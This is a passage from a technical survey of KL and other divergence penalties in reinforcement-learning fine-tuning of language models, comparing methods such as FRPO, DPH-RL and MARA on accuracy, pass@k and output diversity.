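When responses come from the policy, the penalty on token t is f(u_t)/u_t, and the total penalty is the average of the sum of these terms. Raising the log-probability of token t changes this total in two ways:

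1. The policy samples the response more often, which contributes the penalties on all its tokens. Those on tokens before t drop out on average, because they were already settled when the policy chose token t. The penalties on token t and later tokens remain.
2. The ratio u_t rises, which changes the penalty on token t itself at the rate f'(u_t) − f(u_t)/u_t.

Adding the two cancels f(u_t)/u_t, and the gradient of the total penalty is

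E[Σ_t (f'(u_t) + Σ_(j>t) f(u_j)/u_j) ∇log π(y_t|s_t)].

The local term f'(u_t) is the f-DPG weight for a single token. The second term is the sum of the penalties on all later tokens. For reverse KL, the whole weight is, up to a constant, the sum of log u_j from token t to the end of the response.

GRPO's penalty includes only the second change in the list. Differentiating k3 gives token t the weight 1 − 1/u_t, which depends on no other token. Suppose one opening leads to text with a KL of 20 nats from the reference, and another leads to text with none. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 2 units of reward larger for the first opening. The full gradient therefore makes the policy less likely to choose that opening. GRPO's penalty does not, but it still pulls the later tokens toward the reference once the policy reaches them.

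Tang and Munos tested the difference by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with reverse KL between whole responses as the objective. The two models started far apart, and training with k3 in the loss made little progress. The correct gradient for each token reduced the KL, and including later tokens reduced it faster, especially with techniques to limit noise. k3's poor result is partly due to the choice of test, which measures reverse KL, while k3 minimizes something closer to forward KL.

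### FRPO

Yao and colleagues turned the reverse KL gradient into a training method, Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization (FRPO). Each token's advantage is

(r − group average)/(group standard deviation) − β Σ_(j≥t) log u_j.

In the 200-token response with a ratio of 1.05 at each token, a penalty with β = 0.01 lowers the first token's advantage by 0.098 and the last token's by 0.0005.

FRPO adds the penalty after GRPO has divided the reward by the group's standard deviation. When answers are either right or wrong, this division makes GRPO effectively maximize 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. The slope of this function is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05. If FRPO subtracted the penalty from the reward before the division, the penalty would be rescaled too, and its strength would vary from prompt to prompt.

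The division causes a worse problem when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a group. With the penalty in the reward, however, the rewards still differ slightly because of KL, and dividing by their standard deviation scales these differences up to the usual size of an advantage, no matter how small β is. This may be why training collapsed at all three model sizes when Yao and colleagues put the KL penalty in GRPO's reward.

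Qwen3 base models were trained on about 12,000 mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. The table averages six benchmarks with equal weight. Accuracy is the average over 16 answers.

| Model | Measure | No KL | KL in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Accuracy | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.7% |
| 1.7B | Pass@16 | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| 4B | Accuracy | 42.5% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| 4B | Pass@16 | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
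| 30B | Accuracy | 49.9% | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| 30B | Pass@16 | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

FRPO did best by a wide margin on the largest model, where it also kept higher entropy, but on the 4-billion-parameter model the ordinary loss penalty had higher accuracy on all six benchmarks. On the smallest model, the three methods had almost the same accuracy.

The loss penalty raised accuracy by 6 points on the middle model and lowered it by 4 on the largest, so the size of FRPO's lead depends heavily on how the baseline performed. The published settings include β = 0.01 for FRPO but no β for the loss penalty, so the two penalties may have differed in strength.

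In another test, run only on the smallest model with k3 as the estimator in FRPO, reverse KL had a higher pass@16 than forward KL on five of the six benchmarks and averaged 52.4%, compared with 47.8% for forward KL. The exception was AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, where forward KL scored 18.9% and reverse KL 11.8%. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

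This advantage depended on how the penalty was computed. Because k3 is never negative, its sum over later tokens always counts against a response. The researchers tried to correct for this by subtracting a baseline equal to the average penalty per token times the number of tokens left. With this baseline, reverse KL averaged 47.9% and forward KL 46.4%. Unlike a true baseline, this one changes the average gradient, because the number of tokens left depends on what the policy writes next. The paper gives two formulas for forward k3, one for samples from the policy and one for samples from the reference, but doesn't specify which the experiment used.

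The researchers made k1 the default in FRPO, arguing that penalties assign credit to tokens better when they can be positive or negative. The final scores for reverse KL don't show this advantage. Average pass@16 was 52.2% for k1 and 52.4% for k3 without the baseline.

### KL in the reward or in the loss

The collapse with KL in the reward does not carry over to other algorithms. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems and found that k1 in the reward worked best. Their method subtracts the average reward of the other answers but does not divide by a standard deviation, which fits the explanation that GRPO's division causes the collapse.

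Each combination of estimator and position was tested with β from 0.05 to 1:

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable | Unstable in some runs |
| k3 | Partial or complete collapse | Stable |

The pattern matches the gradients in the single-token example. k1 in the loss adds only noise, and k3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference. k3 in the loss has the wrong gradient for reverse KL but still pulls the policy back toward the reference.

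Of the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its average relative gain over k3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions for the Qwen model. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. At β = 0.1, Shah and colleagues also tested each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives a correct gradient. Both versions scored higher than k3 in the loss alone.

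Part of this could be due to a difference in how strongly the penalties restrained the policy at a given β. Lower values of β gave better results, so the weaker penalty had an advantage. The policy trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference in forward KL, but this doesn't show that k3 was the stronger penalty, because k3 in the loss roughly minimizes forward KL and would have the same effect at equal strength. In a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training without any KL penalty did best.

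A penalty helped more when the answers came from an outdated copy of the policy, as happens when one set of computers generates answers while another trains the policy. Shah and colleagues let the copy fall 5, 10 or 20 updates behind. Training could become unstable without a penalty, and either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized it.

Zhang and Ba argue instead that in long reasoning, where the reward is reliable, a penalty on each token should ignore the tokens that follow. Their evidence comes from training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, a method with a response-level KL penalty, averaged 10.6% on seven datasets, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. But WARP and GRPO are separate algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the later-token term.

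Their other results suggest that noise matters at least as much. With forward KL, replacing the sampled estimate with an exact sum over the 32 most likely tokens plus a sampled estimate for the rest raised the average from 34.8% to 42.3%. (Forward KL also beat reverse KL here, unless they added a term that encouraged entropy.) Both figures come from runs where the reference slowly follows the policy, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves more than how far it ends up from the original model. Adding up later penalties makes the gradient noisier, particularly in long responses, which could explain why the theoretically correct term does not always help.

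### Per-token trust regions

A related line of work uses a trust region, which limits how far each update can move the policy from the copy that generated the responses. PPO and GRPO set this limit using the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and ignore the token once the ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. This ratio is a poor measure of change for rare tokens. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100 but changes by only about 0.1 percentage points, while one that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and changes by 19 percentage points.

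DPPO therefore limits the change in the token's probability, a simple estimate of TV. TROLL enforces a KL limit for each token by solving a small optimization problem. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRPO, which replaces DPPO's cutoff with a smooth penalty on the squared change in probability. Beyond a threshold, where DPPO would ignore the token, this penalty pulls its probability back.

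Across six training setups, DRPO was at least as accurate as the best of the other methods on two sets of competition problems. Replacing DRPO's penalty with a forward KL or TV penalty gave worse results. The DRPO paper attributes this to their gradients, because the slope of TV takes only two values and the slope of forward KL depends on the probability ratio, which can be extreme for rare tokens.

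## Jensen–Shannon and forward KL penalties in reasoning training: DPH-RL

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each of the policy's answers and gives a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training on these rewards makes correct answers more likely and doesn't require human comparisons or a learned reward model.

RLVR can raise accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering pass@k at large k. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, but pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%.

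If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts, or pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves each of two problems 30% of the time has an average pass@1 of 30% and an average pass@16 of over 99%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises to 45% but average pass@16 falls to 50%.

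Zhou attributes the decline to correct answers that are too rare for training to find. When p is 1%, 92% of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Updates on other problems can then erase the rare solution. The decline is not universal. In *The Best of N Worlds* (2025), the best result among 128 attempts got worse on the programming dataset CodeContests but not on LiveCodeBench, another programming dataset.

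Pass@k measures diversity only indirectly, because it counts solved problems rather than distinct solutions. A model that gives the same correct solution in a third of its attempts at each problem has an almost perfect pass@16.

### Rehearsing solved problems

DPH-RL (Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL) tries to prevent the decline with a forward KL or JS penalty. It comes from *The Choice of Divergence*, which appeared in September 2025 and at the ICLR conference in 2026. The method has two stages:

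1. Before training, the original model answers each prompt eight times. Prompts with enough correct answers (at least six for Llama and seven for Qwen) go into a solved set, and the rest into an exploration set. The model then answers each solved prompt once more, and the prompt stays in the set only if this answer is correct.
2. During training, exploration prompts receive the usual clipped policy gradient loss with no divergence penalty. Solved prompts receive only the penalty, with strength η, and no reward. Each step uses 2,048 new answers and 256 stored ones.

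An f-divergence is an average over the reference model's answers, so the trainer can sample those answers once, store their log-probabilities, and avoid running the reference model during training. An ordinary reverse KL penalty averages over the policy's new answers, and the reference model has to score each one.

The gradient of this average raises the log-probability of a stored answer with strength −u f'(u). For forward KL, the strength is always 1, which makes the loss identical to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The table includes η and scales the results so that forward KL equals 1. Negative values lower the answer's probability.

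| Penalty | η | u = 0.01 | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 | u = 1 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (DPH-F) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| JS (DPH-JS) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0 | −5.8 |
| Alpha, α = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Alpha, α = 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0 | −1.1 |

JS and the alpha-divergences hold each stored answer near its original probability, while forward KL keeps raising it. This difference comes from their generators. As α approaches 1, the alpha generator approaches −log u + u − 1, which is the forward KL generator, −log u, plus u − 1. The added u − 1 averages to zero over all of the reference model's answers, but not over a fixed set of correct ones.

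A theorem in the paper gives a stronger guarantee of improvement than earlier theory if the stored answers beat the policy's own by a margin δ. But the same δ must hold for every prompt, and the margin is zero on exploration prompts, so the overall guarantee is no stronger than the earlier one.

### Results on database queries

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries for the Bird dataset, then tested it on Bird, on Spider (another SQL dataset), and on six mathematics benchmarks unrelated to the training. The baselines were GRPO without a KL penalty, GRPO with reverse KL, and DAPO, a GRPO variant with a looser clipping limit and no KL penalty. Greedy accuracy is measured on a single answer, generated by choosing the most likely token at every step. The mathematics column averages pass@k, with k between 8 and 64.

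| Method | Bird: greedy | Bird: pass@16 | Spider: greedy | Spider: pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Alpha, α = 0.2 | 60.1% | 69.1% | 75.4% | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 60.8% | 69.8% | 75.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% |
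| Alpha, α = 0.8 | 60.5% | 70.4% | 75.8% | 83.6% | 58.8% |
| DPH-F | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

DPH-F and DPH-JS kept mathematical ability at about its original level, while the three baselines lost 8 to 12 points. On SQL, the two DPH methods reduced the decline in pass@k but did not eliminate it. Both scored slightly above the original model on Bird at pass@8 but below it at pass@16, and on Spider they lost at least 7 points at pass@16. The researchers ran each method three times and picked the model with the highest pass@16 on Bird, so the Bird scores are somewhat inflated.

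With a 32-billion-parameter model, DPH-JS did raise pass@16 on Bird above its original level, from 79.8% to 81.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 78.8%.

To measure variety directly, the researchers also prepared a model that wrote SQL in five styles and sampled 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with reverse KL, most answers shared a single style. Forward KL preserved much more of the variety.

### Results on mathematics

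The researchers also trained two models on mathematics problems and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy is the average over many sampled answers.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | Reverse KL | DPH-F | DPH-JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | 20.0% | 20.9% | 20.1% | 21.3% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pass@k | 55.1% | 51.8% | 49.6% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy | 22.3% | 41.4% | 40.6% | 41.4% | 42.3% |
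| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pass@k | 65.4% | 67.7% | 68.0% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

For Qwen, average pass@k rose under every method, so there was no overall decline to prevent. DPH-JS's 3-point lead over GRPO is also fragile. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so five problems on three small competition benchmarks account for three quarters of the lead.

### Divergence or rehearsal

The reverse KL baseline differs from DPH-RL in more than the divergence. It trains on every prompt for reward, and it applies its penalty to the policy's new answers instead of stored correct ones. The direction of its KL penalty is also uncertain, because the paper describes the baseline as standard GRPO, whose usual k3 penalty has the gradient of per-token forward KL.

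The alpha rows are more informative because they change only the divergence and use the same stored answers as DPH-F. On mathematics, α = 0.2, which is fairly close to reverse KL, scores 9.5 points above the reverse KL baseline, and DPH-F scores 3 points higher still. Most of this benefit appears to come from rehearsal and from how the method splits the prompts. On Spider at pass@16, however, α = 0.2 is no better than the baseline, while DPH-F scores 5.6 points higher than α = 0.2. That gain may come from the divergence or from forward KL's constant upward push on correct answers.

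On Spider, splitting the prompts also helped on its own. With η = 0.01, the JS penalty is almost absent, and the main change from DAPO is that the model no longer earns reward on solved prompts. Pass@16 was 80.8%, compared with 76.7% for DAPO, and raising η to 0.2 added 3.3 points. On Bird, removing the solved prompts did not help, and pass@16 rose only with the stronger penalty, from 68.1% to 72.4%.

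A further ablation of DPH-JS varied how many of the eight answers had to be correct for a prompt to enter the solved set.

| Correct answers required | Solved prompts | Bird: greedy | Bird: pass@16 | Spider: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 692 | 61.4% | 73.5% | 87.2% |
| 7 | 1,529 | 61.3% | 73.6% | 87.2% |
| 6 | 2,248 | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% |
| 5 | 3,175 | 60.2% | 74.0% | 88.9% |
| All prompts in both sets | 8,958 | 57.4% | 76.6% | 90.3% |

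Rehearsing every prompt gave the highest pass@16, which on Bird exceeded the original model's, but greedy accuracy fell below GRPO's. The strictest threshold did well with few prompts, partly because the researchers kept all eight answers to each. The amount of rehearsal therefore changes pass@k about as much as the choice of divergence does.

DPH-RL lacks a control that applies reverse KL to the same stored answers. This control would need the generator u log u − u + 1, because the usual u log u has its minimum at u ≈ 0.37 and would make the stored correct answers less likely.

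### Later tests of DPH-RL

*DyJR* (2026) appears to contain the only 2026 rerun of DPH-RL, and it is not independent because the two papers share authors. *DyJR* trained Qwen3-4B-Base on hard mathematics problems and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks. DPH-RL scored 31.3%, compared with 30.8% for DAPO and 29.8% for GRPO. DPH-RL and DAPO had one run each, so the half-point gap is weak evidence that DPH-RL is better. *DyJR* also reports SQL results for DPH-RL, but they are identical to those in the original paper and probably do not come from new runs.

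The paper's own method, DyJR, replaces the original model's answers with correct answers from the last eight training steps. It scored 34.1%. One ablation tests the choice of answers separately from how training uses them.

| Source of replayed answers | Ordinary policy gradient | JS penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Only prompts with all eight answers correct | 30.1% | 30.4% |
| Prompts with the most correct answers first | 32.6% | 34.1% |

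Changing the selection of replayed answers shifted scores by 2.5 to 3.7 points, while adding the JS penalty raised them by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. With the better selection, forward KL scored 32.5% and reverse KL 29.4%. This comparison is the closest available test of the divergence alone, and it favors JS. But all the penalties used the same coefficient, which makes JS half as strong as the KL penalties near the reference. Also, if the reverse KL run used u log u on stored answers, it would have lowered the probability of correct answers.

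*DyJR* also measured how varied the models' reasoning was on 50 problems, using a language model to group 16 solutions to each problem by strategy. The original model used at least two strategies on 78% of problems, the GRPO-trained model on 12%, and the DyJR-trained model on 58%. Some of these strategies led to wrong answers.

Zhou found that a reverse KL penalty can also protect pass@k if it applies to different prompts. His method does the opposite of DPH-RL: it trains for reward on prompts that the original model solved at least once in eight attempts, and applies only reverse KL to the rest. Over three runs, average pass@256 was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO, and pass@1 rose from 25.1% to 29.0%. In a single run, simply dropping the unsolved prompts gave a pass@256 of 70.5%, so part of the gain came from not training on them. (Zhou's breakdown by difficulty is hard to use. It counts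 654 lost problems among those the original model rarely solved, but only 201 overall.)

### Lower reward under forward KL

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, got a less favorable result for forward KL. They tested the direction of KL in a version of PPO with two penalties, rather than in their main method, DAR. The first was a reverse KL penalty toward the original model. The second used either reverse or forward KL to pull the policy toward π_t, the copy of the policy that had generated the current batch of responses.

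He et al. trained Qwen2-7B on prompts from the helpfulness part of HH, and a larger language model scored the responses. Across three runs, forward KL gave steadier reward curves but lower final reward. They conclude that forward KL made the policy too conservative.

The way they applied the penalty casts doubt on this explanation. They subtracted (π_t/π) log(π_t/π) from the reward. A forward KL penalty placed there pushes the policy away from its anchor, as in the PPO baseline that Wang and colleagues first tried. For example, a token 10% more likely than under π_t receives a bonus of 0.087. The experiment shows only that this implementation earned less reward, and doesn't test a correct forward KL penalty.

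The two studies also differ in other ways:

| | DPH-F | Forward KL in the PPO test |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Stored correct answers from the original model | The policy that generated the current batch |
| Prompts with the penalty | Already solved | All |
| Reward | Automatic check | Score of 1 to 10 from a language model |
| Penalty strength | 0.01 | 0.014, if the settings matched the reverse KL version |
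| Main measures | Greedy accuracy and pass@k | Average reward |

The strengths are not directly comparable because the reward scales and training algorithms differ. The results do not contradict each other, since He and colleagues did not measure diversity. DPH-RL lets the policy change freely on unsolved problems, whereas a penalty on every prompt may hold back learning. DPH-JS showed the same drawback when it rehearsed all prompts.

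Forward KL toward a moving anchor is not always harmful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds an anchor from the current policy by removing its least likely tokens and rescaling the rest. It applies forward KL toward this anchor only at unlikely tokens that remain after the filtering and appear in below-average answers. This protects words such as "wait" and "however", which can start a new line of reasoning. Qwen3-14B-Base trained this way reached 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above earlier methods.

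### Forward KL and pass@k in distillation

Distillation can also be used to compare the two directions of KL, because a student can learn from the same teacher under either one. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), forward KL gave a much higher pass@10 than reverse KL on number puzzles when the student learned from its own answers, though pass@1 was similar. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) found that forward KL scored higher than reverse KL on reasoning problems from pass@8 onward (87.8% against 86.9% at pass@32), but not on SQL.

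*Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) found the opposite on six mathematics benchmarks, where the share of problems solved within eight attempts averaged 45.9% for reverse KL and 44.5% for forward KL. Reverse KL also had the higher average pass@16 in the small-model test of FRPO.

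## Why a different divergence may not preserve diversity

Replacing reverse KL changes how strongly training favors better responses, but not how the best policy divides probability among responses with equal rewards. For any smooth, strictly convex generator, the best policy has the density ratio u = (f')⁻¹((r − λ)/β), or zero where truncation applies. Only the reward r varies between responses to the same prompt, so responses with equal rewards have equal ratios and keep their reference proportions.

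### Equally good responses

Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, using algebra in 39.6% of its answers and geometry in 0.4%. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, the best policy uses algebra 99 times as often as geometry, whatever the divergence and whatever β. Even if all the wrong answers disappear, geometry only reaches 1%. (TV is an exception, because it leaves open how tied best responses share the probability that moves to them.)

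The rare solution still becomes more likely, rising from 0.4% to 1%. When correct answers receive equal rewards, each is at least as likely at the optimum as under the reference, so training to the optimum cannot make a rare solution rarer, though it may stay rare. If training lowers pass@k below the original model's, something else must be the cause, such as interference between problems or a policy that has not reached the optimum.

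With right-or-wrong rewards, the smooth penalties share one set of best policies for a single problem. Each of these policies multiplies the reference probabilities of all correct answers by one factor and those of all wrong answers by another, so its accuracy determines the whole policy. Switching from reverse to forward KL therefore has the same effect as changing β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the β that produces a chosen accuracy under reverse KL. To reach 90%, β must be 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

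Training normally uses one β for all problems, and the divergences do differ in that case. For each penalty, the table shows the effect of a single β on three problems. We choose the β that raises accuracy from 10% under the reference model to 90% on the first problem, then apply it to a harder and an easier one.

| Penalty | β | Reference accuracy 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.23 | 45% | 90% | 98.8% |
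| JS | 0.46 | 88% | 90% | 96.1% |
| Forward KL | 0.11 | 89% | 90% | 94.7% |

JS and forward KL allow much larger gains on the hard problem because their slopes level off at large ratios, and they leave more wrong answers on the easy problem. This could raise pass@k without making the correct answers to any one problem more varied.

### The penalty shapes the target

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader argument, first presented in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe how a limited model fits a fixed distribution. In reward maximization, the penalty helps determine the target distribution, and a flexible enough model can match that target under either forward or reverse KL. The model's diversity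 then depends on the shape of the target.

The reverse KL solution, π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, and the forward KL solution, βπ_ref/(λ − r), can each have one peak or several, depending on β, the rewards and the reference.

GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, maximizing reward with a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to minimizing KL(h‖π) for any fixed distribution h. For the two to be equivalent, h would have to include a term equal to the reward times π, so it would change with the policy. Maximizing the penalized reward is instead equivalent to minimizing β times the average of π/p − log(π/p) − 1 under the reference policy, where p is the optimal policy for the forward KL penalty. Intuitions about fitting a distribution by minimizing forward KL therefore may not apply to a forward KL penalty.

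The solution's concentration depends on the size of the reward gaps relative to β. The table shows how much probability the lower-reward response keeps when two responses have equal reference probability. β is 1 for every divergence except JS, where it is 2 so that the penalty matches the others near the reference.

| Reward gap | Reverse KL | JS | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 28% | 29% |
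| 10 | 0.005% | 0.23% | 4.8% |
| 100 | below 10^(−41)% | below 10^(−20)% | 0.5% |

The worse response shrinks toward zero under all three, but much more slowly under forward KL.

A ratio of 100 between gap and β is realistic. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a common setting. Under reverse KL, this makes the better response about 10^43 times as likely as the other. Under forward KL, it is only about 200 times as likely, which leaves the other response a probability of about 0.5%. They call a solution multimodal if all high-reward responses have high probability, and 0.5% is hardly high. For pass@k, though, the difference between the two divergences is large. In 256 attempts, a response with a probability of 0.5% appears at least once 72% of the time, while the reverse KL policy would almost certainly not produce it.

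An action can have nonzero probability and still never be sampled in practice, for example if its probability is 10^-43. This weakens the argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a reverse KL penalty prevents mode collapse because it leaves every action with nonzero probability.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, reverse KL makes them equally likely at exactly one value of β:

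β = (r₂ − r₁)/(log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)).

In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a simple policy over 100 tokens with two rewarded regions. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula puts the switching point at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Above the switching point, the policy favors the region that is more likely under the reference, and below it the region with the higher reward. Balancing the two therefore requires a β near this value, and another pair of responses will generally need a different one.

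### Changing the reward instead

The same formula suggests a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, MARA picks as its anchor z the response most likely under the reference among those whose reward exceeds a threshold. It then replaces the reward of every response y above the threshold with

r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

This bonus cancels the reference model's differences in probability among good responses, so the best policy under reverse KL makes them all equally likely. If one correct answer is four times as likely as another under the reference model, the rarer one receives an extra reward of β log 4, which is about 0.0014 at β = 0.001.

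This target is strange for text if taken literally. If the reward function checks only the final number, it accepts a huge number of solutions padded with irrelevant words, and these would make up most of a uniform distribution over correct texts. In practice the policy rarely samples such texts, so training seldom rewards them.

To test MARA on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs across a range of β values and random seeds ended up giving a single answer. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often.

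The closed-form solution does not explain the complete collapse. Both answers earn the same reward, so the best policy keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s at every β. Most collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model preferred, but apparently some settled on 2. Such a run has moved away from the optimum, so randomness in training must be at least part of the cause.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended conversations with a learned reward model. The table gives the score from a different reward model on new prompts, two measures of variety, and the average number of distinct ideas in ten responses. RLOO is the reinforcement learning method they added MARA to.

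| Method | Reward on new prompts | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The number of distinct ideas has a standard error of about 0.25 in each row, so forward KL with MARA is about two standard errors above RLOO, while reverse KL with MARA is not clearly different from RLOO. Every trained model's outputs vary less in meaning than the original model's. In drug design, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the usual method (6,834 against 6,569 at the easier threshold), but they were not more structurally diverse.

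Other proposals also change the training target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the expected-reward objective, which a KL penalty can counteract but not remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability. If the trainer holds that probability fixed during an update, the average gradient is that of forward KL toward a distribution proportional to reward. The method therefore changes both the target and the divergence. *SAGE* (2026) argues that a forward KL penalty also preserves wrong answers, and it reweights the reference to favor promising responses.

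### Strategy collapse under KL and JS

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found that adding a KL or JS penalty to GRPO did not prevent collapse in reasoning training. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose and then fell abruptly, as it did without a penalty. The gains that *The Choice of Divergence* reported for JS and forward KL therefore may not mean that these penalties prevent collapse.

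They explain the collapse in terms of strategies, which are groups of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. Formally, two responses belong to the same strategy if their log-probability gradients have similar dot products with the gradients of other responses. On 500 mathematics problems, these groups roughly matched recognizable solution methods.

Their theorem on penalties shows that, for any chosen ε, the optimal distribution over strategies under KL or JS gives the best strategy at least 1 − ε of the probability if its average reward exceeds the next best by a large enough multiple of β. For example, suppose a problem has four strategies, each with a reference share of 25%, and the other three have equal rewards. For the best one to reach 95%, the gap must be 4.0β under reverse KL and 2.5β under JS. Forward KL also has a threshold, but it is higher, at 14.7β.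 At β = 0.001, success rates of 80% and 79% differ by 10β, which exceeds the thresholds for reverse KL and JS but not the one for forward KL.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The reference gives every strategy some probability.
- Each strategy has a fixed average reward, which requires the mix of responses within it to stay nearly constant.
- The number of training steps is much smaller than the number of tokens in a response.
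- The learning rate is small relative to response length, within limits that the paper specifies, and the copy of the policy that generates responses is refreshed at every step.

It also requires a clear winner. If two strategies always succeed, their rewards are equal and the theorem does not apply.

Concentration alone does not explain a crash in accuracy, since a policy with one reliable method per problem could answer everything correctly. Huang and colleagues argue that accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies across the whole test set. With 500 problems and 80% accuracy, their lower bound on that number is at most about 290, but one strategy per problem already provides 500. The best penalized policy also earns at least as much average reward as the reference policy on the training problems, so a fall below the reference's average there would mean that training had not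 reached the optimum.

The table gives average accuracy over four attempts. Mesh Learning is their remedy.

| Model | Test | GRPO | With KL | With JS | Mesh Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2026 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 69.6% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA | 33.4% | 31.6% | 28.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 56.7% |
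| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 81.6% | 82.2% | 81.8% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA | 38.9% | 42.3% | 44.8% | 47.9% |

The penalties made little consistent difference, except on GPQA, a science test, where the smaller model improved and the larger one got worse. The comparison does not vary the strength of either penalty, so it cannot show whether a stronger penalty would have delayed the crash. By the paper's theorem, the outcome depends on the reward gap divided by β.

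Mesh Learning gives the policy four suggested methods for each training problem and penalizes uneven growth among them. Adding only the suggestions to GRPO brought little or no improvement, so the balancing penalty appears to matter. That penalty is a KL divergence, KL(uniform‖growth shares), where each share reflects how much the average log-probability of a method's correct answers has risen since training began. A divergence can thus protect diversity if it compares methods directly and targets an even balance among them.

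### A policy that cannot represent the target

All the closed-form solutions assume that the policy can represent any distribution. Dymetman examines what happens when it cannot, using right-or-wrong rewards and reverse KL. As β falls to zero, the ideal solution approaches the reference restricted to correct answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model and which is also α-DPG's target. But a language model may be unable to represent the filtered model, and can more easily memorize a single correct answer.

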